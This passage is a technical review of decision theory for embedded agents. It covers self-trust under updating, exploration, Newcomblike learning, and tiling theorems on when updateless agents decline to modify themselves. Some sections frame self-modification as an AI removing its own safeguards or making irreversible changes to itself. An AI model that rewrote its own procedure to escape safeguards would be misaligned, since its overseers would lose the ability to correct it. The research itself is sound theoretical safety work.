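Meulemans and colleagues require agents to have a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent gives positive probability to every possible history followed by every possible action. This ensures that every conditional probability is defined, but not that it is accurate. A broad prior meets the condition easily, for instance if it includes one hypothesis under which everything happens at random. Suppose the agent on the island is almost sure that it stays, and its only other hypothesis, added just to avoid dividing by zero, is that it picks each action by tossing a coin. A jump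 would rule out the first hypothesis, so the agent uses only the coin-toss hypothesis to predict what it would do in the water. If swimming across takes three separate decisions to keep going, the agent gives itself a one-in-eight chance of arriving after a jump. Jumping is then worth 0.125 against 0.5 for staying, so it stays.

An agent might learn about itself faster by reading its own source code. Wyeth expects that this would make the agent nearly certain of its future decisions. Reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction never gives a finite history probability zero, so the agent would not have to divide by zero. It is an open question what happens to the agent's estimates as the probabilities of some actions get very close to zero.

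### How long does a strong belief about oneself last?

Wyeth asks which high levels of self-trust, if a designer gives them to an agent, stay high as the agent updates. He calls this range the basin of attraction for self-trust. He raised the question while trying to prove the theorem that he later marked as broken, but the argument about updating doesn't depend on the broken step.

The agent begins with odds of 1 − δ to δ in favour of the hypothesis that it will follow its own rule in the true environment. Each action and percept multiplies these odds by the probability the hypothesis assigned to it, divided by the probability the rival hypotheses assigned to it. In a deterministic environment, the hypothesis assigns probability 1 to every percept, so percepts never lower the odds. Actions never lower them either if the agent always has a single best action, because the hypothesis assigns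 that action probability 1 too.

When two actions tie, the agent may choose between them at random. If both have probability ½, the true hypothesis assigns ½ to whichever one occurs. A rival hypothesis that happened to predict that action with certainty gains a factor of two, or one bit, over the true one. Wyeth estimates that a single choice among |A| actions can put the true hypothesis behind by about |A| bits in the worst case. For example, if five actions tie and the agent compares them one after another, it chooses the first only if that action wins all four random comparisons, so the true hypothesis assigns it a probability of 1/16.

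These losses can accumulate. An agent that starts with δ at one in a million has odds of about a million to one. Twenty two-way ties that all go as one rival predicted would cut the odds against that rival by a factor of about a million. If that rival had most of the remaining weight, the agent would be left roughly undecided. Wyeth therefore assumes a single best action at every step when he claims that near-optimality lasts forever.

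The chance of such a run is small, and a standard result about fair bets, Ville's inequality, limits it. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching $c. When the agent's hypothesis about itself is true, the combined weight of the rivals divided by the weight of the truth behaves like this gambler's money. The probability that the agent's trust ever falls below 1 − δ′ is therefore at most

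[δ / (1 − δ)] × [(1 − δ′) / δ′].

If δ is one in a million, the chance that self-trust ever falls below 99% is less than one in 10,000, however many ties occur. This also holds in stochastic environments. Random tie-breaking can therefore erode self-trust in unlucky cases, but a designer can make these cases as rare as desired by starting with a smaller δ.

Wyeth wants the agent to be able to lose its trust in itself. If radiation makes the agent misbehave, the hypothesis that it follows its own rule is false, and updating should remove that hypothesis. But updating doesn't correct the agent that stays on the island, because its trust in itself only grows each time it stays.

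### Agents that learn about themselves and each other

Meulemans and colleagues use the merging theorem to study several agents that predict one another. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself, so its prior can link its own policy to the policies of others. For example, suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be running either of two programs, and is certain that the other player runs the same one. It then considers two possible universes, each with weight ½, and its total expected prediction loss is at most one bit. If its beliefs about itself and the other player were independent, the true combination would have weight ¼ and the upper bound would be two bits. Meulemans and colleagues caution that these are only upper bounds, and that linked beliefs do not always lead to better predictions.

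They argue that an ordinary preference for simple hypotheses creates such links, because a universe in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run different programs. These links change what an agent should do. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If an agent believes with probability c that the other player's choice will match its own, whichever choice it makes, cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth c + 3(1 − c) = 3 − 2c, so the agent cooperates when c is above ¾.

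To give such agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle class to whole universes. They also introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that programs can use directly instead of building their own from an oracle's answers. It mixes over a class of programs that includes agents that consult it, and its forecasts must be consistent with how those agents act on them. They prove that such a predictor exists.

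The results on long-run behaviour assume a grain of truth and use two notions of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to that agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to other agents' choices. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is also a best response given the true links, and all agents use the same method to work out what would follow from a different choice.

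| Setting | Agents with linked beliefs approach |
|---|---|
| Repeated game; each agent sees all actions and knows its own payoffs | a subjective embedded equilibrium, and an embedded equilibrium under additional conditions |
| General environment; agents may see only part of what happens | a subjective equilibrium in which the agents' behaviour may also be correlated |

In both settings the agents come within any chosen ε of the equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer showed that agents approach an ordinary Nash equilibrium in repeated games when they keep their beliefs about themselves separate from their beliefs about others.

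Because the equilibrium is subjective, an agent's best response to its own beliefs may be a poor response to the facts. Like the agent that always takes the $5 bill, it may never test the belief that makes its choice look best. Two copies that always cooperate get a good outcome, but they also never observe what would happen if one of them chose to defect, so the belief that makes them cooperate comes from the prior and isn't tested by their experience.

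### What exploration adds

Exploration gives an agent evidence about actions it would otherwise avoid. In one construction with a reflective oracle, this can work even when the agent doesn't know how to interpret the evidence. In each round, the world has a hidden state, and with probability ε the world overrides the agent and carries out a random action. The agent's observation reveals whether there is an override, but it encodes the hidden state in a way the agent doesn't know, and the code can differ between rounds with and without an override. The agent reports an expected utility for each action, and the action with the highest estimate occurs unless there is an override.

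The agent also receives the true joint distribution of overrides, observations, actions and utilities as its prior. This distribution and the agent's behaviour depend on each other, and the reflective oracle ensures that a consistent distribution exists. The agent's belief about its own policy is therefore correct from the start. The open question is how it should value the actions it rarely takes.

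To value an action in the present state, the agent combines the rounds in which it chose that action with those in which the world forced that action. It can use the forced rounds only if it knows which of their observations correspond to the same hidden state. The agent considers every possible matching and adopts the one with the highest expected utility under its prior.

For an action that the agent often chooses, its own choices supply most of the evidence, so a wrong matching does little harm. Let U_max be the largest possible size of the utility. In rounds without an override, with probability at least 1 − √ε, the agent's estimate for the action it takes is within

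4 × U_max × √ε

of the true expected utility. If U_max is 1 and ε is one in 10,000, the estimate is within 0.04 of the truth at least 99% of the time. For an action the agent never chooses, all the evidence comes from forced rounds, and the estimate depends entirely on the matching.

A second theorem states that the agent nevertheless gets the highest expected utility possible, given that the world sometimes overrides it. The proof argues that the correct matching gives an estimate of exactly this utility, and that the agent adopts a matching whose estimate is at least as high. However, the proof treats the agent's estimate for its chosen action as exact, while the first theorem only limits the error, so a wrong matching's estimate could be slightly higher than the utility the agent actually gets. A short calculation, which is new here, shows that the result still holds approximately. In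 the estimate for an action that the agent takes with probability p, forced rounds have a weight of (ε/|A|) / (ε/|A| + (1 − ε)p). Multiplying by p and adding over all actions gives at most ε/(1 − ε), and a wrong matching can change the forced part by at most 2U_max. The agent therefore loses at most 2εU_max on average, or 0.0002 in the example.

The setting is narrow because utility depends only on the action and the hidden state, not on whether the agent chose the action or the world forced it. Such an agent fails at Troll Bridge, a problem in which exploring itself leads to a bad outcome. The forced crossings go badly, so the agent avoids crossing. It also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. It picks its matching from the prior, as an updateless agent would, but then values each action within the state it infers from its observation. On tails, it calculates that paying costs $100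 and brings in nothing.

Random overrides also explore only one action at a time, so an agent may have to wait a very long time for a useful sequence. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it, which lets it explore whole plans. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues analyse, the agent follows the best policy for the environment it has drawn until the remaining rewards have little weight. On the island, such an agent could jump and swim as a single experiment. But the method assumes that the agent will carry out its plan, and the one-step agents were meant to avoid that assumption.

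### When exploration teaches the wrong lesson

In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, suppose each copy intends to cooperate but defects by accident 1% of the time, independently of the other. When one defects by accident, the other nearly always cooperates, so an accidental defection earns 2.98 on average, while cooperating earns 1.98. An agent that learns from this record will conclude that defecting is better. But if it acts on that conclusion, its copy will too, and each will earn about 1. The accidents show what happens when one copy's action changes but their shared policy stays the same.

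Bell, Linsefors and colleagues analyse this problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* for agents that learn a value for each action. In one of their examples, a single self-driving car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days, so caution looks like a good policy. Once people know that all such cars are cautious, they cut in front of the cars, and journeys take longer.

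The simplest case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, transparent box behind. Bell and colleagues let the prediction depend on the agent's probability p of taking only the opaque box. With their payoffs, taking one box is worth 10p on average and taking both is worth 5 + 10p. Taking both is therefore better by 5 at every value of p. Yet the policy as a whole is worth

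p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues prove that such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one that takes only actions with the highest value given that policy. This condition applies in the states that the agent visits infinitely often. The proof assumes that the agent increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate for whatever policy it converges to. Common learning methods meet the second assumption if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the agent explores forever, and its learning rates are suitable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which is worth 5, half as much as the best policy.

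Exploration plays the opposite role here from the one it plays on the island. If the agent stops exploring, Bell and colleagues can prove only that all the actions it still takes must have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so an agent could settle on taking one box because it had stopped collecting the evidence that taking both is worth more.

Some of these agents never settle on a policy. In one problem, Death predicts whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo and goes to the same city. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. An agent that always takes the action that currently looks best, apart from a shrinking amount of exploration, cannot converge to this policy. A reflective oracle would supply the consistent 50/50 belief directly. Agents that choose more randomly when values are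 close can learn to mix. In an uneven version of the problem, where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues found that such agents reliably learned it if their randomness decreased slowly enough. They also construct a three-action game whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. Agents of this kind almost surely never converge to it, because learning tends to push them away when they get close.

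These agents learn the value of an action with the policy held fixed. UDT 1.0 instead evaluates an action by what the agent should expect given that its policy assigns that action. An agent could learn values for whole policies by following each one for a while and recording the results. In Newcomb's problem, it would see that always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite shows that learners of this type converge to the best of the policies they consider. But such an agent would face the same large number of policies that made UDT 1.1 unattractive.

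An updateless agent faces a further obstacle, because the self-belief condition concerns its prior, and learning changes its beliefs only after it has made observations. The agent could spend some time learning about itself and then adopt its current beliefs as a fixed prior from then on. It would then pay Omega if the coin is tossed later. But if the agent already knows that the coin landed tails when it fixes its new prior, that prior leaves out the heads branch, and the agent keeps the $100.

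## Does knowing its own procedure stop an updateless agent from wanting to change it?

An agent that can edit its own program can also deal with a bad policy by changing the procedure that produces it. In the coin game, an agent that expects to take $10 on both sides would gain by rewriting itself to take $20. A decision procedure tiles if an agent that uses it does not strictly prefer to replace it with another. The name comes from tilings of the plane, in which a shape repeats endlessly.

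Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give what they call mathematical sketches of tiling results for both versions of UDT. Their practical concern is AI safety, since a safeguard is of little use if the system would rather remove it. Earlier work on agents that act only on what they can prove ran into Löb's theorem, which prevents a consistent formal system from proving, in general, that whatever it proves is true. Such an agent therefore cannot fully trust a successor that relies on the same proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues build on this.

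The main theorem is that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if it knows its own procedure and four other assumptions hold. Knowing the procedure is not enough on its own, because the agent may know that its procedure chooses badly.

### When the agent picks a whole policy

In the formalism, some actions modify the agent's policy. Each modifying action m has a counterpart m̂ that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. If m is a robot rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron, m̂ is the robot pretending to do so. To find a policy's effective behaviour, one replaces every modifying action with its counterpart and changes the policy so that it directly chooses the actions the modification would have forced.

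Policy fairness is enough to ensure that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. This assumption requires any two policies with the same effective behaviour to have the same expected utility. In a fair world, expected utility can depend on whether an agent walks east, but not on whether it is written in C++. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good counterpart that doesn't self-modify. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since a world could otherwise reward agents for rewriting themselves.

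Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation determines every action, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust. They want a theorem that respects Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. UDT 1.0 is a better candidate for such a theorem because it makes each decision only when the relevant observation occurs.

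Demski and colleagues' first theorem about UDT 1.0 assumes policy fairness and policy coordination. Policy coordination means that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then at every observation that policy's action must look at least as good as the agent's own action. This assumption rules out bad fixed points directly. Demski and colleagues call it "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it believes its decisions are good.

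### Five assumptions and a chain of inequalities

The main theorem replaces policy coordination with assumptions about how the agent reasons. Suppose the agent considers a modifying action m at observation o, and let o′ be another observation. Let W(a, b) = E[U | π(o) = a and π(o′) = b], where a is a non-modifying action.

The proof compares two ways of choosing an action at o′. The separate choice s is the action UDT 1.0 picks there, which has the highest E[U | π(o′) = b]. The joint choice j is the action at o′ that belongs to the best pair, the one with the highest W(a, b). The agent may not yet have worked out which actions s and j are. The assumptions are:

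- limited self-modification: m fixes the action at exactly one other observation, o′, and the action it fixes there, bₘ, is not itself a modification;
- fine-grained fairness: modifying is worth the same as acting like the twin and already having the fixed action in one's policy, so E[U | π(o) = m] = W(m̂, bₘ);
- faith in the joint argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "I take whatever the joint choice is" as from the best pair it can name, so maxₐ E[U | π(o) = a and π(o′) = j] ≥ max W(a, b);
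- action coordination: the agent is certain that the separate and joint choices agree, so P(s = j) = 1;
- knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it does what UDT 1.0 picks, so P(π(o′) = s) = 1.

The proof starts from the value of modifying and ends at the value of the best ordinary action:

1. E[U | π(o) = m] = W(m̂, bₘ), by limited self-modification and fairness.
2. W(m̂, bₘ) ≤ max W(a, b), because the maximum covers every pair.
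3. max W(a, b) ≤ maxₐ E[U | π(o) = a and π(o′) = j], by faith in the joint argmax.
4. That equals maxₐ E[U | π(o) = a and π(o′) = s], by action coordination.
5. That equals maxₐ E[U | π(o) = a], by knowledge of the procedure, since a condition that the agent is already certain of can be dropped.

No modification therefore looks better than the best non-modifying action at o.

The last assumption does not require the agent to know what it will do. If it knew the result of every such comparison, it would give all other actions probability zero, and its estimates for them would be undefined, as with the $5 and $10 bills. The theorem requires an agent that knows its rule but has not worked out all the rule's consequences. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the agent must then hold consistent beliefs about its own expectations, and leave the framework for such beliefs to future work.

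The restriction to one fixed action is severe, and future theorems are expected to relax it only partly. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never observes all the consequences.

### A game in which the agent is right to change itself

Demski and colleagues describe a game in which an agent twice chooses between a red button and a green one. It forgets its first press, but at the second it learns which press it is making. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. This is the coin game with half the payoffs, so UDT 1.0 can settle on red.

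To turn this into a test of the theorem, suppose that on the first occasion the agent can also press green in a way that fixes its second press as green. Its prior treats the two entries in its policy as independent, with these probabilities:

| | Red | Green | Green, fixing the second press |
|---|---|---|---|
| First press | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| Second press | 0.99 | 0.01 | not available |

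At the first press, red is worth 0.99 × $5 = $4.95, green is worth 0.01 × $10 = $0.10, and fixing the second press is worth $10, so the agent strictly prefers to modify itself.

At the second press, the policy's entry matters only if the agent has not already fixed it. In those rare cases, the first press was more likely red than green, so pressing red is worth about $9.88 and pressing green about $9.85. UDT 1.0 picks red, as the agent expects, so the agent's beliefs about its own procedure are nearly correct at both observations.

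Action coordination fails in this game. The separate choice at the second press is red, but the joint choice is green because the best pair is green and green. In the chain of inequalities, every quantity is $10 through step 3. The value falls to $5 at step 4, where the separate choice replaces the joint one, and the agent's small doubt lowers it to $4.95 at step 5.

The modification helps here, raising the agent's winnings from $5 to $10. If the agent instead expected to press green both times, the two choices would agree, and fixing the second press would gain it nothing. Action coordination excludes games in which UDT 1.0 needs modifying, so the theorem cannot show that the procedure should be left alone in general.

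An appendix to *Understanding Trust* contains an earlier version of the theorem with a stronger coordination assumption, under which learning the action at one observation never changes the best action at another. No prior can satisfy that assumption in the red and green game, because the best color to press is the one that matches the other press. The version in the main text does not rule out the game when the agent expects to play it well.

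### When the agent doubts its own comparison

An agent can also want to modify itself when its procedure would have chosen correctly. Suppose the first observation has no effect, and at the second the agent chooses between X, which it values at 0.8, and Y, which it values at 0.3. It knows that it will take whichever has the higher value, but it has not yet put the two numbers side by side, and it gives probability 0.8 to choosing X. Leaving the choice open is then worth

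0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

Fixing X in advance is worth 0.8, so the agent would give up as much as 0.1 to force itself to do what it would have done anyway. The agent knows its procedure, and its separate and joint choices agree, but it lacks faith in the joint argmax.

Demski and colleagues compare this kind of faith to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle. A short, elementary, unpublished derivation shows how close the assumption comes to violating it. Under action coordination and knowledge of the procedure, the agent is certain that it takes the joint choice. Conditioning on that choice as well therefore changes nothing, and the quantity at the end of step 3 is maxₐ E[U | π(o) = a]. For each a, that expectation is an average of W(a, b) over the actions b the agent might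 take at o′. An average can equal the highest possible value only if every action with positive weight has that value.

So if the agent's probabilities obey the ordinary rules, the three assumptions make the agent certain that, given its best action at o, it will take one of the best actions at o′. It can be unsure which one it will take only if the possible actions tie. Such ties need not be trivial, since a good chess player may regard each possible move as equally good news, given that the player's own calculation selects it.

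### When a later decision has different correlations

The fairness assumption also excludes real difficulties. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden considers an evidential agent that rewrites itself. He argues that its successor will try to benefit those the original agent was correlated with when it made the change, but will not cooperate because of new correlations of its own.

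A critic of updateless tiling applied this point to updateless agents. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose the agent's later choice will match that of a similar agent, but its earlier decision whether to modify itself is unconnected to the other agent's choice. If it leaves itself alone, both cooperate and it gets 2. If it modifies itself to defect, it expects 3, because the other agent still cooperates. Fairness would require that modification to be valued at 1, as if the other agent defected too.

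Demski replied that every tiling result depends on assumptions, and that this one requires a later action to have the same correlations as an earlier modification that enforces it. He finds this natural for a theory that judges agents only by their policies. His critic thought it was a large assumption. A person programming an AI probably decides much as other people would, whereas a vastly more capable AI facing the same question a thousand years later may decide more as other advanced AIs would.

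### How the assumptions compare with the self-belief condition

Knowledge of the decision procedure is a form of self-trust in which the agent has no doubt about what it does. Action coordination also concerns which action the rule picks, but adds that this action belongs to the best pair. Faith in the joint argmax concerns how much the agent expects from its action. Limited self-modification restricts which changes are available, and fairness restricts how the world responds to them.

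The self-belief condition, by contrast, gives a high probability to one policy, and the value of that policy follows under the assumptions of the earlier proof for finite games. This leads to a tiling bound, which is also unpublished. If fairness holds and the best policy π* contains no modifications, no modification can be worth more than V(π*). The agent values π*(o) at V(π*) − δ or more, so a modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most δ. The bound holds even when several policies tie for best.

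But an agent that is content with its procedure can still do badly. The agent that was 98% sure of AB in the numbered-copies game wins nothing, yet it expects $10 at each number. Since no policy pays more than $10, no modification could look better to it. In the red and green game, the agent that wanted to change its procedure had nearly correct beliefs and had found a way to do better. So tiling doesn't imply good performance, and it isn't always desirable.

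### Replacing omniscience with learning

The unsigned 2026 draft *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to remove the requirement that an agent know the value of a choice before making it. The draft appears to be unreviewed, and only some of its steps are correct.

The draft first shows that if faith fails slightly, so that the inequality in step 3 holds only up to an error ε, a modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. This is correct because the error enters once and the other steps do not enlarge it. In the example with X and Y, ε is 0.1, which is also the most the agent would give up to fix its choice.

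A second bound, also correct, allows for doubt about the other two assumptions. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and G is the statement that an assumption such as action coordination holds. If two conditions C and C′ amount to the same thing whenever G is true, then

E[U | C] ≤ E[U | C′] + P(not G | C) + P(not G | C′).

Only cases where G is false can make the two expectations differ, so the total error is at most the sum of the probabilities of those cases. The total preference for modification is then at most the sum of the faith, coordination and knowledge errors.

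The draft next argues that these errors vanish on average as the agent learns. It uses a learner from Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of bounded inductive rationality (2023), which tests hypotheses that each consist of a recommended action and a promised reward. If each pair of actions has a fixed average reward, and the learner's records track these averages, its average shortfall from the best pair tends to zero. But this learner, like UDT 1.1, chooses the actions at both observations together. In the red and green game, it would compare all four pairs and find that green twice is best. The result therefore does not show that UDT 1.0 learns to coordinate.

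The treatment of the other two errors has a more basic gap. The draft's lemma divides by the probability of a condition, so it applies only when that probability is positive. But the error terms take a maximum over every non-modifying action, including actions the agent never takes, and the lemma gives no bound for those. The same gap keeps the agent on the island from jumping. The lemma also relies on rules for consistent beliefs about large mathematical statements, and Demski and colleagues only conjecture that these rules help.

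The draft adds assumptions about the game to make action coordination hold. In one version, an action at one observation is best whatever the agent does at the other, and beliefs about the two actions are independent. A weaker version requires only that the action the agent takes at one observation be a best reply to every action at the other. Both versions exclude the red and green game, because the best press at one observation there depends on the press at the other.

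A third version drops these restrictions and has the agent explore. The agent tries every pair of actions infinitely often, but with decreasing frequency, so it measures the value of each pair directly. This avoids the problem of untried actions and covers the red and green game, but only for an agent that can repeat the situation many times and plan both actions together.

Even if every step were sound, showing that the agent's preference for modifying itself vanishes on average would be a weak guarantee against a permanent change. Suppose an agent strictly prefers to modify itself only on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It has this preference in 1,000 of the first million rounds, or 0.1%, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. But if the modification is irreversible, the agent makes it permanently in round 1.

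### Should the prior be the standard?

Defenders of UDT also use tiling to argue for judging agents by their prior. An agent that updates would commit to paying Omega if it could do so before the coin toss, so it would rewrite itself to stop updating. They conclude that the agent's designers should have made it updateless from the start. Demski and colleagues also treat tiling as a test of rationality, since a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent.

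Wyeth accepts that capable agents would stop updating for future decisions, but denies that they would undo the updates they have already made. An agent that rewrites itself today uses today's beliefs to do it, so it still refuses to pay if it has already seen tails. This reply seems right. The argument supports being updateless from the moment of the change, which is a much weaker conclusion than being updateless from an original prior.

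Wyeth therefore wants designers to build agents that update at least until they know as much as the designers do. An agent that is updateless from the beginning gives up resources in the actual world for the sake of worlds that its designers already know are not actual. Wyeth considers this an alignment failure even if the agent is powerful enough to absorb the loss, because evidence never overrides its prior. In an earlier post, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, he warned that such an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

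An updateless agent learns from evidence when that is the best policy under its prior. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. Omega asks for $10 on heads, and pays $100 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, UDT 1.1 uses those tosses to estimate the bias, and pays if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, it gives no special weight to the actual ones, so UDT 1.1 ignores them too and pays whatever they show.

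This is a good answer when the prior describes the situation correctly, but Wyeth's objection concerns priors that do not. Demski and colleagues concede much of this for agents with limited computing power, whose earliest beliefs about mathematics can be almost arbitrary. They call such a prior "terrible" and want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous, but they do not yet know how to achieve this.

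### Demski's answer

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, had already raised a similar worry with a repeated mugging. Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. Judged from the prior, each payment is as good a bargain as the first, so UDT pays forever, losing $10,000 every 100 weeks for the benefit of a world that does not exist.

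A defender of UDT can reply that it departs from what looks best in the actual world only when its prior gives it a good reason. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior is not necessarily a good one. Someone can trust another person's beliefs, or their own later beliefs, more than their present ones without knowing what those beliefs are. People are also unsure which prior they would endorse. If designers had narrowed the human prior to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one would be catastrophic, they would want an AI to find out which was right and act on it.

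Demski suggests a condition called eventual learning. The agent still follows UDT, but its prior takes in each observation after a delay, so it eventually updates on everything it has seen. It could pay Omega for a while, then stop once its prior included the result of the coin toss. He uses the condition to show what ordinary UDT lacks and doesn't present it as a settled rule of rationality. Eventual learning also brings back some of the incentive to self-modify, since an agent that expects to update later may want to prevent that update. When he wrote the essay, he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT, and he expected that an agent with a broad prior would modify itself out of ignorance anyway.

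Another of his suggestions is to treat the choice as a bargain between possible worlds. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will ask five times. Paying twice leaves $300 in the branch where Omega asks and $20,500 in the other. An agent that maximises the product of its wealth in the two branches would pay twice, since that gives 6.15 million and paying three times gives 6.1 million. Ordinary UDT maximises expected dollars, so it would pay all five times and leave nothing in the branch where Omega asks.

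*Geometric UDT* (2025) develops this into a proposal. Demski imagines an AI that gives equal probability to two hypotheses about what people value. If they value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100, and if they value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90. The AI will soon observe which is true. If utility under each hypothesis depends only on the world in which that hypothesis is true, UDT learns the answer and acts on it, because doing so is worth 95 on average and always making rainbows is worth only 50.

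Now suppose the utility function under each hypothesis gives equal weight to what the AI would do in the other world. Always making rainbows is worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 100 on average. Acting on the evidence is still worth 95, so a UDT agent makes rainbows even after it observes that people want puppies.

Geometric UDT starts from the policy that an updating agent would follow and treats it as the outcome if bargaining between hypotheses fails. It then picks the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that starting point. In the example, every extra rainbow comes at the expense of puppies, so neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses. The AI therefore keeps the starting policy and makes whatever people turn out to value. If a trade would benefit both hypotheses, the AI makes it. The chosen policy still maximises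 expected utility, but under a "fair" prior that the bargain determines rather than the agent's honest prior.

Demski acknowledges a serious defect in this rule. If one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another, any gain for one is a loss for the other. The product of gains is then zero even for changes that would benefit every other hypothesis, so the rule does not favor those changes. With a broad enough set of hypotheses, every value has its opposite and no improvement is possible.

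One reader of the proposal objected that if people really do care equally about both worlds, making rainbows everywhere is correct. Demski replied that he wants a guarantee that holds whatever people's true values are, not the best average over his uncertainty. The bargain provides this guarantee, but only relative to an updating agent. If people value rainbows, Geometric UDT gets 100 where ordinary UDT would get 200, and if they value puppies, it gets 90 where ordinary UDT would get nothing.
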